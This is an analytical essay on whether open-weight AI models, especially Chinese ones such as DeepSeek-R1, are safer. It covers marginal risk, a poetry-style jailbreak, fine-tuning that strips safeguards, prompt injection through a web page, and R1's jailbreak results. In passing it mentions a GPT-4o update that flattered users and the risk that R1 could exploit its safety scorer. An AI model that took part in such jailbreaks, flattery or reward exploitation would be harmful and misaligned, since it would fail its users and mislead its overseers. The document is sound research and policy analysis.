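# Chinese industry arguments that open model weights make AI safer

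## Open weights and the safety claims made for them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. The Chinese companies have commercial and diplomatic reasons for publishing. They and researchers close to them also argue that publishing makes AI safer, because outsiders can inspect a published model, find its flaws and use it for defence, and because no small group controls it. Critics answer that nobody can take a published model back, and that whoever downloads it can remove its protections.

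*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) profiles the four developers that matter most here. DeepSeek is a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Alibaba, China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Zhipu, a spin-off of Tsinghua University that also goes by Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Moonshot, a start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi. Chinese companies do not always release their models openly, though. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes some models but keeps its flagship image and video generators closed, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

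### What a download contains

Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training adjusts them using enormous quantities of text, and the final values are stored in a set of files. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion weights, while Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion. Users of a closed model don't have access to the files. They send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API), and the developer's computers return an answer.

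People who have the model files can run the model offline, on documents that are not allowed to leave the building. They can record what happens inside it as it runs, which some safety research requires and an API does not allow. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour, and publish the result as a derivative. By Meinhardt and colleagues' count, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025.

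Hardware is the main practical limit on using open-weight models. Some small models run on a phone, but the most capable can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Licences restrain users less. DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 were released under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that developers can do much to enforce stricter terms.

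The download usually lacks the training data and the full training code, so specialists prefer "open-weight" to "open-source". In science and software, open source traditionally means that others can see how something was made and rebuild it, but nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone.

Service safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a developer runs around a hosted model, along with its power to check customers' identities and close their accounts. These safeguards stay with the developer when it releases the weights. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such tools valuable in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off.

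Built-in safeguards, such as a trained refusal to help with a weapon, are part of the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them, but they are fragile. Researchers have developed training methods meant to make these safeguards resist tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific assessment with contributors from some thirty countries, cites work in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the added protection. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide that Zhipu wrote with the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI, warns that users can also weaken the refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data.

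The strongest protection so far is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, since a user cannot recover knowledge the model never acquired. Filtering has worked well in experiments on biological topics, although one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had little effect. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents.

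### Two Chinese words

Much of the argument for open weights comes from Chinese, and two of its key words have no single English equivalent.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. *此安全非彼安全* (赵, 2026), a proposal from Wuhan University to give the two ideas separate Chinese names, defines safety as whether a system harms the world around it and security as whether threats in the world harm the system. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025 signalled a new emphasis on national security and crime, but the change is lost in the usual Chinese translation, which uses 安全 for both words.

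Translations of official Chinese texts vary between "safety" and "security" for 安全. China's national standard for chatbots and similar services is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft. The drafters' own English title uses "security". Translators at Georgetown University chose "safety" because they judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, but much of it concerns what a chatbot may say. At least 90% of sampled output must be free of 31 listed kinds of risk, and the standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion. For similar reasons, China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution about the pledge on 人工智能安全 (AI safety or security) that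 DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed in December 2024, which foreign readers could easily take as agreement with Western worries about AI safety.

A Chinese statement that open source is more *anquan* may mean that open models do less harm, that they resist hackers better, or that a country which has them depends less on foreign suppliers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder, was thinking of national security when he called open and closed source the industry's "two legs". Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For example, a model that helps a bank repel intruders may still explain nerve agents to anyone who asks.

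开源 (*kaiyuan*) is the ordinary Chinese word for open source, and Chinese speakers also use it for models whose weights alone are public. The related slogan 开源开放, "open source and openness", is even looser. It dates from the government's 2017 AI plan, and the state news agency Xinhua has applied it to chip designs. Xi Jinping endorsed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, but this was not a promise that Chinese companies would publish the weights of their best models. DeepSeek used a narrower term, 开源权重 ("open-source weights"), in its December 2026 policy on releases.

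### Four claims

That policy makes its case for openness in a single sentence, which 程 (2026) reported for a Chinese technology outlet in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. It states that open weights speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders inspect and verify a model's behaviour, keep data under local control, and add customisable defences that reduce dependence on any single point of failure. Tse and colleagues had published almost the same sentence a month earlier. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, so the two documents are better read as a shared position than as the independent views of two companies.

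The arguments about innovation and local data mostly concern usefulness. The safety case consists of four claims, which are not unique to China. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) already listed transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models.

**Transparency.** A developer's account of its own model may be mistaken or flattering. Outsiders who have the weights can test that model under conditions they choose and examine its internal workings. This makes false accounts easier to catch and gives developers more reason to be accurate. Evidence for this claim would be a case where outsiders used the weights to confirm or refute something specific a developer had said, and where API access would not have been enough. Weights alone give limited transparency, and Tse and colleagues concede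 that nobody can fully reproduce how a model came about without the data and training code.

The outside-scrutiny argument comes from open-source software, where many readers find bugs that the original developers missed. Applied to models, it assumes that the developer has overlooked some flaws, that a large and varied crowd of testers will find more of them, that the finders will report them rather than exploit them, and that the repair will reach the people who use the model. The last step is difficult because a company can repair a hosted model for every customer at once, but a repair to published weights helps only those who download the new version. A convincing example would therefore show that an outsider needed the weights to find a flaw and that users replaced their old copies with the repaired version. A fair comparison would also include closed developers who let selected auditors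 examine their weights privately.

**Use by defenders.** The argument is that attackers will use AI whatever any one company publishes, so defenders need capable models too. On this view, defenders need to run the models on their own machines, because a firm under attack may be unable to send its records to an outside company and because dependence on a few closed providers is itself a weakness. One incident in which an open model helped where a closed one was unavailable would show that the benefit is real. It would not show that releases make people safer overall, since attackers can download the same files. Tse and colleagues describe a race in which defenders must adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them. In English, most of this would count as a claim about security rather than safety.

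**Less concentration of power.** In this argument, the danger is that a few companies or governments control a technology everyone else depends on. Published weights let others use, study and adapt AI without asking permission, and give them some say in how societies govern it. The claim holds only if people outside the leading companies and countries run models close to the frontier (the highest capability available at the time) and make decisions about them that the developer cannot overrule. Downloads alone would not show this, because users may still rely on someone else's chips or cloud service. The safety gained by spreading control would also have to exceed the danger of giving more people the same capability. Of the safety claims made for open weights, this one is the most closely tied to commercial and diplomatic interests. A company that is trying to catch up benefits when its rivals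 lose market power, and Beijing presents openness as a contrast to American export controls.

### The counterargument

The first argument against publishing a model's weights is that it can't be undone. Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. After the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because deleting its own copy would leave everyone else's working.

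The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users will lack the skill or the wish to remove them, and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power. But Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the altered version for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

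Developers also lose the ability to monitor how people use a model once they download it. A company that hosts its model can notice a customer looking for ways to attack a power grid, close the account and keep the records. It has no such records for downloaded copies, and it cannot tell how many are running or trace a particular misuse to its source, so it learns less about which risks were real.

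This argument also assumes that the model is capable enough to make a difference to someone planning harm, that this person has the means to run it, and that a closed model's safeguards would probably have stopped them. Those safeguards do sometimes fail, since people have misused closed services through their public interfaces, and customers can sometimes override a hosted model's refusals through the developer's own fine-tuning service. The strongest evidence for the argument would be an attack that used a downloaded model and that a hosted service would have blocked. Tests in which a model with its safeguards removed gives substantial help with such an attack would also count, and they can be done without anyone being harmed.

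### Marginal risk

Both sides can accept most of these facts and still disagree about a particular release, because they compare it with different things. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what already available models and tools make possible. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps:

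1. Specify the threat: who would do what, and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences already in place.
4. Show what the release would add to the risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues examined threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and found too little research to say how much risk open models added.

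How much risk an open release adds can depend on the baseline. In August 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. Compared with those two models, which anyone could already download, gpt-oss-120b added little on this measure. It would have added a lot if only closed models had reached that level, since a closed model's developer can still filter and monitor its use. DeepSeek's December 2026 release tiers use both the strongest open-weight models and the frontier as baselines.

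The risk also depends on potential attackers. Webster asks whether anyone has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only a better open model. If not, releasing a more capable model changes little, however alarming its test scores. His answer is "maybe and maybe not", which seems about right, since potential attackers don't make themselves known.

The method can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose each new model raises some risk by 5% over the last, and each developer compares its model only with what is already public. After ten releases the risk has grown by 63%, yet each developer can truthfully say that its own model added very little. Tse and colleagues accept this point and advise developers to review periodically whether the accumulated rise in capability has changed the threshold for release.

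## The researchers' case in a 2025 Shanghai Jiao Tong University report

Chinese academics were defending open models well before Zhipu and DeepSeek settled on their shared wording in late 2026. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI: The Value and Future of Cooperation*, published in July 2025, sets out the academic case at some length. Most of it argues that AI developers should work together instead of racing each other. It covers safety much more briefly, and the researchers claim less about it than the companies do.

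Eight people drafted the report. Three, including the first-named, Jia Kai, work at Shanghai Jiao Tong's School of International and Public Affairs, two at Tsinghua University, one at Beihang University, and two at AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute. The report lists two Shanghai government bodies, one of them the city's internet regulator, as "guiding institutions". The drafters also ran a survey with ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face that Alibaba co-founded in 2022, according to the World Internet Conference. Alibaba thus helped produce an academic report that praises the company's Qwen, among other models, which makes the report's doubts more informative than its praise.

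The report defines open-source AI broadly, as publishing software, tools, models, datasets and the like so that others can use or build on them. It doesn't specify how much a developer has to publish to qualify. Its main examples, Qwen and DeepSeek, are open-weight models.

### From cooperation to safety

The drafters begin by arguing that faith in scaling laws (the finding that models improve predictably with more data and computing power) turned AI into a contest that only a few rich companies could afford, and that those companies kept their methods to themselves. DeepSeek then showed with V3 and R1 that a developer with limited resources could build a strong model. The drafters conclude that competition is only one way for AI to develop, and that open release makes another way possible.

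The researchers' alternative is cooperation, which they say has three elements. The parties recognise that they depend on one another, look for shared interests, and change how they make decisions. The researchers draw on game theory for the third element. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does what is best for itself given what the others are doing, while in a Kantian equilibrium, each player picks the course it would want everyone to follow.

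The difference between Nash and Kantian reasoning could matter for safety. Suppose two developers each discover a trick that defeats the safeguards of both their models. Publishing a warning is somewhat embarrassing for the discoverer and mostly helps its rival, so under Nash reasoning both may keep quiet, whereas under Kantian reasoning both publish and end up better protected. But the drafters offer no evidence that AI companies think in the Kantian way. The companies' willingness to release models doesn't show it either, since a developer that is behind its rivals can have purely selfish reasons to be open.

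The drafters never lay out their safety argument in one place. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. AI's hardest problems are too varied for any one company, so progress depends on cooperation.
2. Open release lets a large number of people use models, alter them and work together on them.
3. These people, along with model-sharing platforms and outside testers, find risks and bring them under control.
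4. Safety is a public good, so companies and countries should share the work of providing it.
5. With the right governance, an open ecosystem therefore becomes safer.

The researchers have evidence for the first two steps. DeepSeek's results count against the idea that spending alone decides who leads. ModelScope had more than 16 million developers from over 30 countries and more than 70,000 models, and Qwen had been the model that others most often built on since October 2024. These figures show that a very large number of people use and alter open models, but not that many of them are looking for dangerous flaws. DeepSeek's low costs have no obvious bearing on safety.

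The safety argument depends most on the third step, which has the least evidence. The drafters say the Chinese open-source community has set up ethics initiatives, community rules, reviews of whether models' content complies with regulations, codes of conduct and third-party safety tests. They write that these pool developers' wisdom and form a closed loop in which risk control and quality improve together. They don't describe any flaw that the community found and fixed, or compare safety before and after these measures. Several of the measures, such as third-party testing, don't depend on openness.

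This step relies on an analogy with open-source software, where crowds of volunteers have improved shared programs, but the researchers themselves doubt that the analogy fits. They write that models are so complex and hard to interpret that developers can't easily "write code together" as software volunteers do. They add that the classic software freedoms to use, study, modify and redistribute a program are hard for anyone to exercise alone on a large model because of the cost. They think people in AI have to aim directly for the cooperation that followed naturally from those freedoms in software.

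The fourth step expresses a value, and it also suits China's interest in global governance. In 2024 the same team published a report on AI safety as a global public good, and the 2025 text presents Chinese open models as a contribution to "global public goods" and an opening for international cooperation. The premise serves Beijing's diplomacy, but it may still be true. Economists define a public good as something that nobody can be prevented from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Knowledge about safety fits this definition well, because everyone can use a published test or defence.

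Open model weights also fit the definition of a public good, which is a problem for the argument. If nobody can be kept from using them, attackers can't be either. The drafters describe both safety and open models as public goods without considering that supplying one might damage the other.

The conclusion also stops short of claiming that openness itself makes AI safer. In their proposals, the drafters call for reforming safety governance to make the open-source ecosystem safer. In this wording, the added safety comes from the reform, so someone who thinks that open release adds risk and that governance has to make up for it could agree. DeepSeek and Zhipu go further by crediting open weights themselves with letting outsiders verify a model's behaviour and with reducing dependence on single points of failure.

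### What the developers thought

The survey is the most useful part of the report for judging how widely people in the field share the safety claim. It ran from 14 to 19 July 2025 on ModelScope's home page and in its developer groups, and drew 1,136 valid responses. The sample was not random, and respondents probably leaned towards openness, since 70% said they had joined an open-source AI community because they believed AI should be open.

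Of those surveyed, 61% said that open source sometimes or greatly helps to make AI safer, the lowest figure for any of the six benefits listed. Each of the others got more than 70%. Only 28% chose "greatly" for safety, compared with 42% for faster innovation. Better control of safety risks was the most common reason for choosing a closed model, picked by 43%, while 32% gave it as a reason for choosing an open one. Asked what most holds back the use of open-source AI, 37% chose "unknown safety risks", the top answer, one point ahead of AI not being open enough.

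These results measure opinion, and the questions left the meaning of *anquan* open. Still, the results make it hard to present "open is safer" as the settled view of China's open-source developers. The drafters also read the answers as a sign that the community has reservations.

The researchers are vaguer about what could go wrong. They acknowledge that people still dispute how openness affects safety, that nobody can be sure the risks are controllable, and that releasing frontier models creates a new challenge for governance. But they don't mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they don't discuss the fact that a developer can't take back published weights.

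The report calls for the open-source community to govern itself on safety, with many parties building the arrangements together, and for a narrower gap between those who can manage AI's risks and those who can't. It also calls on people to "govern in application", which means learning about problems from real use and responding as they appear. That advice suits hosted models better than downloaded ones, because developers can do little about downloaded copies already in use. The report says that recognising the importance of open source doesn't mean letting it develop without order, but it suggests no test that a model should pass before release and no capability level at which a developer should withhold the weights.

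### Other Chinese researchers

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now works at Tsinghua University, had put the case more strongly in Paris five months earlier, on a panel before the AI Action Summit of February 2025. According to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an account from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, she said Chinese academics and companies see open source as helpful "despite its risks" because it lets people find and deal with safety vulnerabilities quickly. She was more concerned about the complete opacity of some large companies' models.

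This is nearly the same as the industry position, and Fu presented it as one that academics and companies share. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, objected that open source leaves the technology open to criminals. But he granted that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. The two didn't really contradict each other, because Fu was talking about how people discover flaws, and Bengio about what bad actors can do with a model whether or not anyone has discovered its flaws. Settling the matter would require knowing which effect is larger, and neither offered an estimate.

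Other Chinese academics keep openness and safety further apart. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, writing in *Beijing Review* in July 2026, praised DeepSeek and Qwen for lowering barriers to AI research and use. He treated risk separately, calling greater awareness of it "equally essential" and warning that data breaches and cyberattacks by AI agents are outpacing the rules meant to deal with them. He values open source for spreading access, which is an argument about development and diplomacy, and doesn't claim that it makes models safer. Zheng and Li (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also describe advantages and shortcomings of both open and closed development in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence*.

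By August 2026, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model in the world. In CISS's podcast episode *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), the centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, talked to Chen Tianhao, who teaches public policy and law at Tsinghua, and Li Xiaojian, a doctoral student there who also runs a company called Fangcun Leap. The first seven and a half minutes or so cover much the same ground as the Shanghai report: why companies are turning to open models, what the models are good for and whether they can be global public goods. The speakers then spend at least 27 minutes on harder questions about the governance problems of more powerful open models, ways of testing them and the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

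Two of the later topics bear directly on the idea that outsiders will keep developers honest. One is the value of third-party evaluation and a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks", meaning tests whose contents the testers keep private. Testers have good reason to do this, since developers can train a model on questions they have seen. But outsiders who have the weights still can't check a developer's published score without seeing the test. The other is runtime safety, or how an agent behaves while it is working. That depends a good deal on the tools and permissions its operator has given it, which inspecting the weights doesn't reveal.

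The researchers agree with industry that openness spreads access and that outside scrutiny is useful. They add conditions missing from the companies' one-sentence case, especially independent testing and rules for the most capable models. Chinese policy has been moving in the same direction. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

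### The same case from American companies

None of the four safety claims depends on anything specific to China. American technology companies made all of them in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and hosted on Microsoft's website. The companies were worried that the United States might ban Chinese open models, though the letter never mentions China. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

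Nvidia's copy of the first version lists 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the security firm CrowdStrike, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and organisations with roots in open software such as Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend even though they offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Amazon signed later. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories in the end, including European and Asian companies such as Siemens, SAP, Mistral and Japan's Sakana AI. Anthropic, which sells closed models, is missing from the August list. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are also missing, as the title would suggest.

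The signatories argue that open models increase transparency and allow many teams to find and fix vulnerabilities. They say that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", almost the same phrase that appears in DeepSeek's policy five months later. Unlike the Shanghai team, they also argue that closed models aren't safe by default, because someone can break into them or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't see. This argument is fair but incomplete. If thieves copied a closed model's weights, the developer couldn't get them back either, but a company can try to prevent theft, and it gives up that attempt when it publishes the weights.

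The signatories are more frank about the main objection than the Shanghai researchers were. They write that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them on release and altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because it would deprive defenders of these models. That is a reason not to ban all open weights, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to publish a particular model. It also leaves out the option of giving vetted defenders access to a closed model.

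Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose 37 founding companies included some of the signatories. The founders attached more conditions, with Cybersecurity Dive quoting their call to combine openness with strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs. As evidence, they cited that summer's intrusion at Hugging Face, which turned to a Chinese open model for help.

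The American companies also have commercial reasons for wanting open models. Most of the letter concerns competition, lower costs and customers' freedom to change suppliers, and much of its advice to policymakers is about money and regulation. It defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and calls for the government to give start-ups access to computing power. It doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. The letter appeals to "American technological leadership", while the Shanghai report appeals to global public goods. Two groups with opposed national interests use the same safety argument, which shows that the argument can be separated from those interests. This doesn't make the argument much more likely to be true, because companies on both sides profit from it and neither text describes a flaw in a model that outsiders found and repaired.

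### How well the comparison with software works

The American signatories argue from history instead. They begin with the programmers of the 1980s who shared their code, point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and conclude that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The software analogy is therefore more important to their letter than to the Shanghai report, whose drafters had already noticed a problem with it.

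The problem lies in how people make repairs. A program's source code is a list of instructions that a trained person can read. If an outsider notices that a program lets in anyone who leaves the password blank, she can find the faulty line, fix it and send the correction to the program's maintainers. They can see exactly what she changed, run their tests and accept it. Someone else can repair a different part on the same day, and both corrections can go into the next version.

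She has nothing like this to read in a model's weights. If she finds that a model refuses to explain how to make a poison but does so when she asks in verse, there is no faulty line to look for. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers working together, most of which also help the model do harmless things. Researchers can sometimes connect a behaviour to a pattern of activity inside a model and alter it, but that is very different from reading a program.

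Developers usually correct a model by fine-tuning it on examples of the right behaviour. This changes many weights at once, and nobody can check the repair by comparing the old weights with the new ones. The developer has to test the model again to learn whether it refuses harmful requests written in verse, still gives in to other tricks, or has become worse at chemistry homework. Two volunteers' repairs may interfere with each other because both change the same weights.

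In this respect, weights are less like source code than like a compiled program, the machine-readable version that a software company sells while keeping the source private. The model's equivalent of source code would be the missing training data and code.

The analogy to software holds up better for testing. Programmers find many bugs without reading any code, by feeding a program strange inputs until it fails, and outsiders can test a model the same way. Testers who have the weights can try as many prompts as their hardware allows without a company closing their account, and they can use the model's internal calculations to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. They can also be sure that the model hasn't changed between tests. But people find plenty of flaws through an API too, so how much the weights help will vary by flaw.

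The comparison is weakest on the question of who a flaw harms. A bank whose web server has a security hole is the likely victim, so it has every reason to install the repair, and the hole becomes less useful to thieves as more banks do so. If the flaw is that a model will help someone make a poison, the victim is somebody else, and the person who wants the help has every reason to refuse the repair and keep the old version. He may even learn which version to keep from publicity about the flaw.

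Some flaws in models are like flaws in software. If a hidden instruction on a web page can trick a model into leaking its user's files, the user is the one harmed, so they will want the corrected version. The record of open-source software is a reasonable argument for publishing weights when the flaws are of this kind, but a poor one when the danger is misuse, which critics of open weights worry about most.

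## DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that openness brings transparency

DeepSeek's R1 is a better test of the transparency claim than any comparison with software, because DeepSeek disclosed a great deal about the model in stages. In January 2025 it put R1's weights on Hugging Face, along with several smaller models and a paper on how it trained them. On 17 September the journal *Nature* published a revised account that included the results of safety tests. By then R1 was the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, with more than 10.9 million downloads, according to Macau Post Daily's *DeepSeek’s R1 sets benchmark as first peer-reviewed major AI LLM*.

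R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review, in which independent experts question a paper before a journal accepts it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to add details about R1's safety and the kinds of data used to train it. Although anyone could already download R1's weights, one reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that if companies don't share much of this process, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

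### How DeepSeek tested R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) compares R1 with V3, an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It reports results for R1 and V3 with and without the "risk control system", a filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service.

The filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords that tend to come up in risky conversations. If it finds one, it sends the whole exchange to V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3 checks whether R1's answer breaks any of them. If so, the service can withdraw the answer. The standards forbid advice on weapons, hacking and self-harm. They also forbid predictions of stock market crashes and require answers to comply with local policies, so *anquan* is as broad here as in the national standard.

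On six public sets of test questions on subjects such as discrimination, scams and violence, R1 with the filter averaged 95.0%, where a higher score is safer. The other companies' models averaged between 92.2% and 95.3%. Without the filter, R1's average was 85.9%. The whole drop comes from one set, HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3% to 35.0%. Guo and colleagues give only one score for R1 on each of the other five sets. They attribute the poor HarmBench result to copyright, since R1 would write out song lyrics on request. But copyright is only one of the areas HarmBench covers, and it seems unlikely to account for a 65% failure rate.

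DeepSeek's own test questions are more revealing. Its researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human judges on more than 95% of a sample. The researchers then combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The table shows the results as percentages.

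| Model | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
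| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from about a quarter to 85.9%, by far the worst result in the comparison. With the filter, the share was 4.3%, mainly because the service refused almost nine in ten questions.

The other companies' figures reflect whatever filters those companies run, so comparing them with unfiltered R1 is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek. V3 is a fairer comparison because it had the same base as R1 and also had no filter. It gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbroken questions. The lack of a filter therefore can't explain why R1 did so much worse, and something in R1's own training is probably responsible. Outside researchers had already suspected this. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, and asked how training a model to reason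 affects its safety.

### What a downloader gets

The results without the filter describe the model that people download, because the filter is a service safeguard that stays on DeepSeek's servers. A company that offers R1 to its own customers can build a similar filter. Guo and colleagues recommend doing so and print the full prompt they send to V3. But someone who wants bomb-making instructions won't install a filter and, judging by DeepSeek's figures, would seldom need to try many jailbreaks. DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy requires the company to test models without service safeguards, which is sensible given these results.

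DeepSeek's researchers describe R1 more favourably than their figures justify. They call its built-in safety moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is about right for direct questions and for a test in 50 languages, where unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%, but it is wrong for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. They also write that R1 does exceptionally well on questions about crime. Its answers to those questions were unsafe 6.6% of the time with the filter on and 28.9% with it off, the highest rate of any model they tested. Still, readers can see these discrepancies only because DeepSeek published the numbers, and it deserves some credit for including a figure as embarrassing as 85.9%.

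All of these tests measure whether R1 will give an unsafe answer, but not how much that answer would help someone who acted on it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. They don't test by how much, so nobody can determine R1's marginal risk from these results.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper briefly notes that open release makes misuse possible and that people can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its safeguards. It reports no tests of R1 after such fine-tuning, so the 85.9% safety score applies only to the unmodified model. It also gives no safety scores for the smaller models released with R1, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek did not train these models with reinforcement learning, the stage in which it rewarded R1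 for harmless answers. Their safety could therefore differ a good deal from R1's, and far more people have the hardware to run them.

### Weights, methods and safety results

People use the word "transparency" for three separate things: publishing a model's weights, which lets others run and study it; publishing the methods used to make it; and publishing what the developer found when it tested for dangers. DeepSeek eventually did all three for R1, but it had to decide on each disclosure separately.

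*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* states that R1 had little safety training, and Guo and colleagues give the details, including numbers that nobody could have read off the weights. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train a separate model to score answers for safety. It then rewarded R1 for answers that scored well, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training. More steps risked teaching R1 to exploit the scoring model's mistakes instead of becoming safer. This short exposure may partly explain why jailbreaks worked so well on R1, and other developers could learn from it.

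Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said that by submitting to peer review "DeepSeek basically showed its hand", as quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. DeepSeek still withheld some information, most importantly the training data. A critique of the paper, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, objects to its limited safety evaluations and calls for mandatory documentation of training data and for independent audits.

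The safety results also came late. DeepSeek's comparison uses some scores from a public leaderboard that its researchers consulted in April 2025, and it includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released only in February, so DeepSeek must have made much of the comparison after R1's release. It may have run other tests earlier, but people had already downloaded R1 about 10.9 million times before the *Nature* paper came out.

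DeepSeek published less about the safety of V3.2, which it released with open weights less than three months after the *Nature* paper. In December 2025, Shakeel Hashim pointed out in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* that the document describing the new model didn't mention any safety tests before release. He called it "extremely irresponsible" if DeepSeek had skipped them. He accepted that the company might have run tests without publishing the results, and he thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. His main worry was that some later model will be, and he argued that its developer needs to find this out before publishing the weights. Anyone could download and run V3.2, but doing so didn't show whether DeepSeek had tested its safety before release.

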